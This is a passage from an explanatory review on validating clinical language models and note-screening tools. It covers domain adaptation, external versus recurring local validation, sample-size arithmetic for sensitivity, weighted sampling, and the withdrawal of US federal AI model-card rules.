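Adaptation can also make a model worse. Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024), in *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem not to be Superior to Generalist Models*, tested medical models on published case puzzles that were probably too recent to be in their training data. OpenBioLLM-8B solved 30% of those from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while the general Llama 3 model it was built on solved 64%. The 70-billion-parameter versions of the two models both solved about 74%. Dorfner and colleagues suggest that the smaller model may have lost general skills or overfitted its medical training sets. Adaptation doesn't always have this effect, since Med42, another medical model, beat its general counterpart by 13 points.

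Mixing general text into the medical training data can limit forgetting, as can merging the adapted model's weights with the original's. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, trained eight Qwen models further on up to 9.5 billion tokens of German medical web text. They merged the new weights with the old ones to keep the models' ability to follow instructions, and tested 18 stages of each model's training.

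The models' answers improved in style sooner than in accuracy. An AI judge's preference for the adapted models' answers reached 90% of its eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions took 3.5 billion. This difference is based on six models and could be due to chance (p = 0.06). On health conversations graded against criteria that doctors had written, only two of the eight models scored higher at the end of adaptation than at the start. A hospital that judges an adapted model by how its answers read could easily stop adaptation too early or adopt a model that has improved little except in style.

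### Borrowing from an older clinical model

A hospital that adapts a model has to do it again when a better general model comes out. Ronaghi, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Adaptation of New-Generation LLMs using Legacy Clinical Models*, propose reusing the old work instead. Their method, Cross-Architecture Proxy Tuning (CAPT), runs three models at once: a new general model, an older clinical model, and the general model from which the clinical one was made. For each next word, the new model proposes its 20 likeliest candidates. CAPT then scores each candidate w as

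score(w) = log p_new(w) + log p_clinical(w) − log p_old(w),

and picks the highest. The last two terms measure how much clinical training changed the old model's preference for that word. Whatever the old models have in common, including their weaker reasoning, largely cancels out.

In one example, the new model was writing a monitoring plan for a patient with a graft in the forearm and was about to put "cardiac". CAPT changed it to "perfusion", meaning blood flow, which is what needs watching in a graft. To see how, suppose the new model gave "cardiac" a probability of 0.30 and "perfusion" 0.20, and clinical training had doubled the old model's probability for "perfusion" but left "cardiac" alone. The scores then correspond to 0.30 and 0.40, and "perfusion" wins. (These numbers are invented.)

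Ronaghi and colleagues combined Qwen3-30B with Me-LLaMA, a clinical model built on Llama 2. The combination beat Qwen3 alone on 8 of 12 measures across six tasks, but many of the gains were small. Macro-F1 fell slightly on two of the three classification tasks, which are the closest to screening, and each of those tests had only 200 examples. The share of radiology summaries that an automatic checker rated free of risk also fell, from 65% to 57%.

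For a yes-or-no screener, clinical training changes the old model's odds of "yes" by some factor, and the formula multiplies the new model's odds by the same factor. If that training had made the old model flag too many notes, the new model would too, and the hospital would have to use its own notes to reset the cut-off.

CAPT mostly changed the new model's wording and documentation style, and barely changed its preferences among medical terms. This makes it relevant to local adaptation, since much of the difference between hospitals is style. A hospital that had fine-tuned an older model on its own notes could in principle transfer that tuning to a new general model, provided it had kept the older model's untuned version. Nobody has tried this. Ronaghi and colleagues didn't test on a second hospital's records, and at least three of their six tasks use notes from Beth Israel Deaconess.

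## External validation or repeated local testing

Most of the tools described so far were tested only once, or never, outside the institution that built them. In a two-page letter to Nature Medicine, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that even a good result on an outside test is too little evidence. They want each hospital to test a model on its own data before using it, and to repeat the test for as long as the model is in use.

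### The proposal

Youssef and colleagues argue that external validation has become the final test before deployment by default, because hardly anyone carries out the real-world studies that should follow it. Researchers often pick an outside data set because it is available, not because it resembles the hospitals that will use the model. Many models also rely on information about how a hospital delivers care, and no one should expect these to work everywhere. Youssef and colleagues would question how a readmission model could do equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. They also cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning tool from a record-software company. After criticism of the model's local performance, the company announced that it would tune the model to each hospital's patients.

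The hospital would first test the model on its own past records. It would then run the model in "silent mode", recording the output and comparing it with what happened to the patients. Finally, it would fine-tune the model on the data from the silent period and keep testing it.

Repeated local testing suits some tools better than others. A hospital that runs a readmission model learns within 30 days whether each prediction was right. If a tool screens notes for memory concerns, a clinician has to read the notes to check it, because later events don't show what a note mentioned. Zvuloni, Celi and Behar (2023), in *Generalization in medical AI*, put recurring local validation at the top of a three-level scale, but they warn that hospitals are unlikely to have a steady supply of labelled data. For hospitals without labels, they suggest unsupervised domain adaptation, which trains the model on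 labelled data from the original hospital and unlabelled data from the new one. This may improve the tool, but the new hospital still can't measure how many cases the tool misses.

Fine-tuning on the silent period's data also uses up those labels, and the letter doesn't discuss the cost of a second batch for testing.

The sepsis example is also weaker than it looks. According to Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, the model's performance dropped at least partly because the outside researchers defined sepsis more carefully. Tuning the model to each hospital's patients would not fix that part of the drop.

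### What an outside test can show

A model that has learned the wrong thing can still pass a local test. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a model for detecting hip fractures in X-rays. Its AUC was 0.78 on held-out images from the sites that had supplied its training data. When the researchers compared fractures with non-fractures in patients of similar age, sex and build, with similar pain and recent falls, the AUC fell to 0.67. After they also matched the images on the scanner and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, which is close to guessing. The model had learned a good deal about which patients the hospital sent to which machine, so it could have passed a local test every year as long as the hospital kept its routines.

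A referral to a memory clinic could play the same role in clinical notes. A screener that relied on referrals would do well at the hospital where it was developed, but it would flag patients whose condition a doctor already suspected. Lasko and colleagues see no reason to stop a model from using such clues, since radiologists also want to know who ordered a scan and why. That argument is reasonable for a tool that helps with diagnosis, but weak for one meant to find patients whom everyone has overlooked. Testing the screener at a hospital with different referral habits could reveal its reliance on referrals.

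External tests also help a hospital choose a tool before it pays clinicians to label its own notes. For example, two of the models fine-tuned in Colombia tied at the first hospital, and only the test at the second hospital showed a difference between them.

Independent researchers can also find faults in a tool that is already in use. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* describes an outside test of the Framingham score for heart disease, which Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommended at the time. The test found that the score's predicted risks were systematically wrong and that using it at the treatment thresholds then in force brought no net benefit.

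### From one outside test to the next hospital

One external test can't show how much a model's performance varies between groups of patients. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for predicting deaths from COVID-19 that was tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The pooled AUC was 0.77, but the 95% prediction interval, the range to expect in a new group, ran from 0.63 to 0.87. If the true AUCs follow a bell curve, that interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.06 between groups. The difference in AUC between two groups picked at random then has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or about 0.085, so it would exceed 0.05 over half the time.

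The predicted risks varied even more. In a new group, the number of deaths could range from about a quarter to almost twice the number predicted.

Adding a second hospital to the training data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Lasko and colleagues note that performance at the added site can then match the original, while performance at a third site is "back to nearly random". Van Calster and colleagues point out that even good results from tens of sites would not guarantee a good result at the next one. They therefore recommend a local validation before any hospital starts using a model. They also question journals that demand an external validation with every new model, because researchers may report only the one site where the model did well. La Roi-Teeuw, van Royen and colleagues similarly conclude in *Don't be misled* that an external validation is often neither sufficient nor required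 before use.

Performance can drop at a new site partly because of the patients there rather than the model. Among 104 models for cardiovascular disease, the median AUC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in outside data. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, the outside AUC was 0.68. About a third of the drop arose because the outside patients, who came from clinical trials, were more alike and harder to rank.

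Considering where the tool will be used resolves much of the disagreement. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends matching the test to the planned use. A hospital that builds a tool for itself can start by testing it on its own past and recent patients, then run it silently. Testing at other institutions matters more when others will use the tool. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) likewise interprets external results in relation to the intended patients, and proposes accounting for how similar the outside patients are to those in the development data.

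A vendor that sells a screener to fifty hospitals needs results from several of them, and each buyer still needs its own test. Mass General Brigham's screener for cognitive concerns has been tested only within one network, so a hospital elsewhere has neither kind of evidence for it.

### Heart failure notes in two Boston hospitals

The result of an external test can depend on which hospital supplies the training data. Sumsion, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records*, built models that decide whether a note records a diagnosis of heart failure. Five annotators labelled 1,400 notes each from Massachusetts General Hospital and Beth Israel Deaconess. The best model was a simple logistic regression that counted key phrases, diagnosis codes and drugs. Its AUC on notes from both hospitals combined was 0.968, compared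 with 0.866 for a classifier built on RoBERTa, a small language model.

The model had an AUC of 0.927 when trained at Massachusetts General and tested at Beth Israel Deaconess, and 0.968 in the other direction. The 95% intervals, 0.908 to 0.944 and 0.957 to 0.976, don't overlap. Testing in only one direction would have shown either a visible loss or none, depending on which was chosen.

Sumsion and colleagues suggest that the hospitals may classify heart failure differently or record different details in their notes. Their sampling method is another possible explanation. They grouped patients by whether the patients had a heart failure code and whether they took related drugs, then sampled notes from each group. The breakdown of the two samples below is reconstructed from the study's tables.

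| | Massachusetts General | Beth Israel Deaconess |
|---|---|---|
| Notes from patients with a code | 700 | 350 |
| Share of these that record heart failure | 48% | 39% |
| Notes from patients without a code | 700 | 1,050 |
| Share of these that record heart failure | 13% | 30% |

A code was a strong sign that the note would record heart failure at Massachusetts General but a weak one at Beth Israel Deaconess, where 310 of the 445 positive notes came from patients without a code. A model trained on the Massachusetts General sample could learn to rely on codes and then miss many of those 310 notes. A model trained on the Beth Israel Deaconess sample would have to rely on the text, which worked at both hospitals. If this explanation is right, the lopsided result came from the sampling as well as from differences between the hospitals.

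Beth Israel Deaconess's notes may also be harder to classify. Sumsion and colleagues report within-hospital performance only for the two hospitals combined, so we can't tell. Training and testing a model within each hospital would show whether they are. If a model trained at Beth Israel Deaconess also scored about 0.93 on held-out notes from there, the move from Massachusetts General did not reduce performance.

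### What an average hides

Suppose a screener is tested at five hospitals with 100 cases each, and finds 90 cases at each of four hospitals and 40 at the fifth. Its pooled sensitivity is 0.80, which doesn't match its sensitivity at any of the five. If the fifth hospital has only 20 cases and the tool finds eight, the pooled figure rises to 0.88 and the failure there is much harder to see. *TRIAGE*, a framework for reporting on medical AI, therefore calls for results from each site as well as pooled averages.

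An average over symptoms can hide a failure in the same way. In *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients*, Thakkar, Silverman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three Llama models at the University of Minnesota to mark 13 symptoms in notes as present, absent or explicitly denied. They tested the models on 362 notes from 23 patients who had vagus nerve stimulation, which uses electrical pulses to treat epilepsy and depression, and on 105 notes from six patients who had other major surgery.

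Overall, the largest model did well on both sets. Its F1 for seizures, for example, was 0.98 on the first and 0.91 on the second, the surgical notes. But its sensitivity for suicidal thoughts fell from 1.00 to 0.80, so it missed one in five of the surgical notes that mentioned them. The middle-sized model's sensitivity fell from 0.98 to 0.70. The smallest model's rose from 0.30 to 0.50, although Thakkar and colleagues write that sensitivity was lower on the surgical notes for every model.

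The main scores could not have shown this because they weight each class by how common it is. If ten of the 105 surgical notes mentioned suicidal thoughts, a model that marked the symptom absent in every note would miss all ten and still have a weighted F1 of 0.86. Thakkar and colleagues reported sensitivity for suicidal thoughts separately because the symptom is clinically important, and they warn against using the tool to detect psychiatric risk elsewhere without further tests.

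Ten is also the smallest number of positive notes that fits the three models' scores of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.50. If there were ten, the largest model missed two, and the interval for its sensitivity by the FDA's method is 0.49 to 0.94. The positive notes came from at most six people, so both misses could be due to one patient's doctor. The second set is not an external validation either, because all the test notes came from the same medical centre and the training data included notes from other patients in both groups.

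### How many cases a local test needs

A test has to include enough cases to measure sensitivity, whatever hospital it takes place in. For a true sensitivity s and n positive notes from different patients, the 95% margin is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n).

The table uses s = 0.62, the sensitivity of the Mass General Brigham screener on its validation patients. The last three columns show how many randomly drawn notes it takes, on average, to find that many positives.

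| Positive notes | Margin either way | Notes at 3% prevalence | Notes at 10% | Notes at 33% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 17 points | 1,100 | 330 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 points | 3,300 | 1,000 | 300 |
| 200 | 7 points | 6,700 | 2,000 | 600 |

In a test with 33 positives, a tool that finds 62% of cases in the long run could find 45% or 79% of them. At 3% prevalence, a hospital that labels 3,300 notes will get fewer than 100 positives about half the time. It would need to label about 3,800 to have a 90% chance of reaching 100.

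Specificity costs almost nothing extra. The 3,200 negative notes in such a sample would measure a specificity of 0.98 to within half a point.

Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome group for validation. Simulations in Steyerberg's *Validation in prediction research* show that a model with a true AUC of 0.80 will usually score between 0.75 and 0.85 with 100 cases, and between 0.78 and 0.82 with 500. With three cases among ten patients, a mediocre model with a true AUC of 0.70 has a 6% chance of a perfect score. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) advises against rules of thumb and recommends calculating the sample size for each model and setting, since many external validations are too small to give reliable answers.

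Repeating the test is even harder, because the hospital then has to detect a change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.70, it needs about 290 positives in each round. At 3% prevalence that is 9,700 notes, or more than 300 hours of a clinician's time at two minutes a note. Detecting a fall to 0.60 would take about 80 positives, or 2,700 notes. For rare conditions, then, most hospitals would have enough clinician time to detect only large drops in sensitivity through recurring local validation by random sampling.

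Staff who follow up flagged notes will measure precision without extra labelling. But they never read the unflagged notes, so they can't detect a fall in sensitivity, which was the main loss in most of the studies that moved a tool between hospitals.

### Sampling more positives

A hospital can label fewer notes if it searches for likely cases and samples those more heavily. It then has to weight each labelled note by the number of notes that it represents. If a group h contains N_h notes and the hospital labels n_h of them, each labelled note counts N_h/n_h times, and

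sensitivity = Σ (N_h/n_h) × (cases found in group h) / Σ (N_h/n_h) × (all cases in group h).

Suppose an archive has 10,000 notes, 300 of them positive. The tool flags 400 notes, 200 of them correctly, so its sensitivity is 200/300, or 0.67. The hospital labels 200 of the flagged notes and 480 of the others, and finds 100 positive notes in the first group and five in the second. Without weights, the estimated sensitivity is 100/105, or 0.95. With weights, each flagged positive counts twice and each missed positive 20 times, because the hospital labeled one in two flagged notes and one in 20 of the others. The weighted estimate is 200/300, which matches the true sensitivity.

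The weights remove the bias, but the sensitivity estimate is still uncertain because it depends almost entirely on the number of missed cases. That number was five but could easily have been two or eleven, so the interval for sensitivity runs from about 0.46 to 0.86. Sampling by the tool's own flags is efficient for measuring precision, but it gives a poor estimate of sensitivity.

A broad search that doesn't depend on the tool, such as a long word list combined with diagnosis codes, is a better way to sample. Suppose the search finds 1,500 notes that contain 290 of the 300 cases. Labelling 500 of these yields about 97 cases and a margin of error close to that of a random sample of 3,300 notes. The hospital should also label some of the 8,500 notes that the search left out. If it labels 500 of those and finds no cases, the 8,500 could still contain up to about 50, because a true rate of 0.6%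 would produce no cases in 500 notes about one time in twenty. The hospital would label 1,000 notes in total, less than a third of what random sampling would take.

Sumsion and colleagues used extra random samples from the two hospitals to estimate their model's error rate among ordinary patients. They reported 1.6%, but they weighted the results incorrectly. They should have multiplied the error rate in each of their four groups by that group's share of patients. Instead, they multiplied it by the share of patients in the group who had heart failure, and those weights add up to 0.21, not 1. The correct weights give about 8.5%. That may be too high, because all the labelled notes contained a word such as "heart", and notes without one are probably easier to classify. A program that flagged nobody would have an error rate of 2.2%, since 22 of the 1,000 random patients in their table had heart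 failure.

### Testing against patients instead of notes

The hospital also has to decide what counts as a case. In *Real-world evaluation of a transformer-based natural language processing system*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied SODA, a tool that finds social problems in notes. Its developers at the University of Florida had reported F1 scores above 0.90 on expert-labelled notes. The new study compared SODA's output with a confidential survey of 414 patients in the same health system.

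SODA flagged none of the 22 patients who said their housing was unstable, though its accuracy for housing was 95%. It also missed all 53 who lacked reliable transport, and found 16% of the 177 who struggled to afford basics. Its average sensitivity across nine problems was 11%.

The researchers say they can't tell how much of this SODA caused. A doctor may never have asked about housing, and some notes recorded "Drug use: No" for patients who reported drug use in the survey. The survey is also an imperfect standard. Of the 22 patients who reported unstable housing in it, only three had also reported it in the questionnaire built into the hospital's record system.

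Labels based on notes show how well a tool reads the notes, but not whether it finds the patients the hospital is looking for. That requires labels based on the patients themselves, because a tool can't find someone whose doctor recorded no signs of the condition. A hospital screening for undiagnosed dementia could test the memory of some unflagged patients. This would be expensive, but a small sample would at least show whether the notes contain enough information for screening.

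### Few tests outside public data sets

Reviews suggest that few researchers test these tools under realistic conditions. *Application of large language models in early screening of Alzheimer's disease* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2026; not the Tian of the Boston screener) covers 25 studies published between 2022 and 2026. Seventeen used public data sets, many of them recordings of people describing a picture or talking, and only seven used real clinical data. The reviewers call for validation at more centres and in more languages.

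*Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026), a stricter review, included 11 studies, only three of them on diagnosis. Two of those three tested brain-scan models on outside data, and both models did worse there. One of these models also predicted patients' scores on a standard memory test, and the share of variation in scores that it explained (R²) fell from 0.90 to 0.25. The third study extracted test scores from clinical notes, and the review reports no external result for it. None of the 11 studies tested a model in prospective clinical use.

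Neither review counts how many note-reading tools were tested at a second institution. *From bedside to bench* describes external validation as still relatively rare for medical prediction models in general.

### Reporting guidelines and federal rules

Reporting guidelines tell researchers what to describe in a paper. TRIPOD is the main one for prediction models, and TRIPOD-LLM extends it to studies of large language models. According to *TRIAGE*, the TRIPOD version for AI in general and a related guideline for diagnostic tests require authors to state where their data came from, how they validated the model and under what conditions their accuracy claims apply. These guidelines make a missing external test easier to notice, but they don't require anyone to run one, and they don't cover vendors that publish nothing.

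From January 2025, a US federal rule required vendors of health record software to disclose 31 facts about any predictive tool the software offered. The software needed to meet this requirement to keep its federal certification, which hospitals rely on to take part in some Medicare programmes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists the facts, which included the tool's intended use, known risks, training data, validation process and performance. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that users had to be able to reach a plain-language description from within the software. A hospital considering a vendor's screener could therefore look up whether anyone had tested it elsewhere.

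The government has now withdrawn that requirement. In December 2025, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, proposed removing 34 of its 60 criteria and all of these AI "model cards". It cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The final rule of October 2026 removed only 14 criteria, and Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that the agency significantly scaled back its plans. But the rule still dropped the model cards, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

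The agency's argument about utility has some merit. For the reasons Van Calster and colleagues give, a hospital that reads "externally validated, AUC 0.85" on a card learns little about how the tool will perform on its own patients. But a buyer would have had reason to be careful if the card had shown no external test, or a test on 30 cases.

Most of the rule takes effect on December 27, 60 days after its publication on October 28, and a few provisions follow on January 1, 2027, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). After that, a hospital that wants the same information will have to ask for it in the contract. It could request the number of cases and the sensitivity at each test site, the labelling rule, and the dates of the notes. It could also reserve the right to run the tool silently on its own labelled notes before paying for it.
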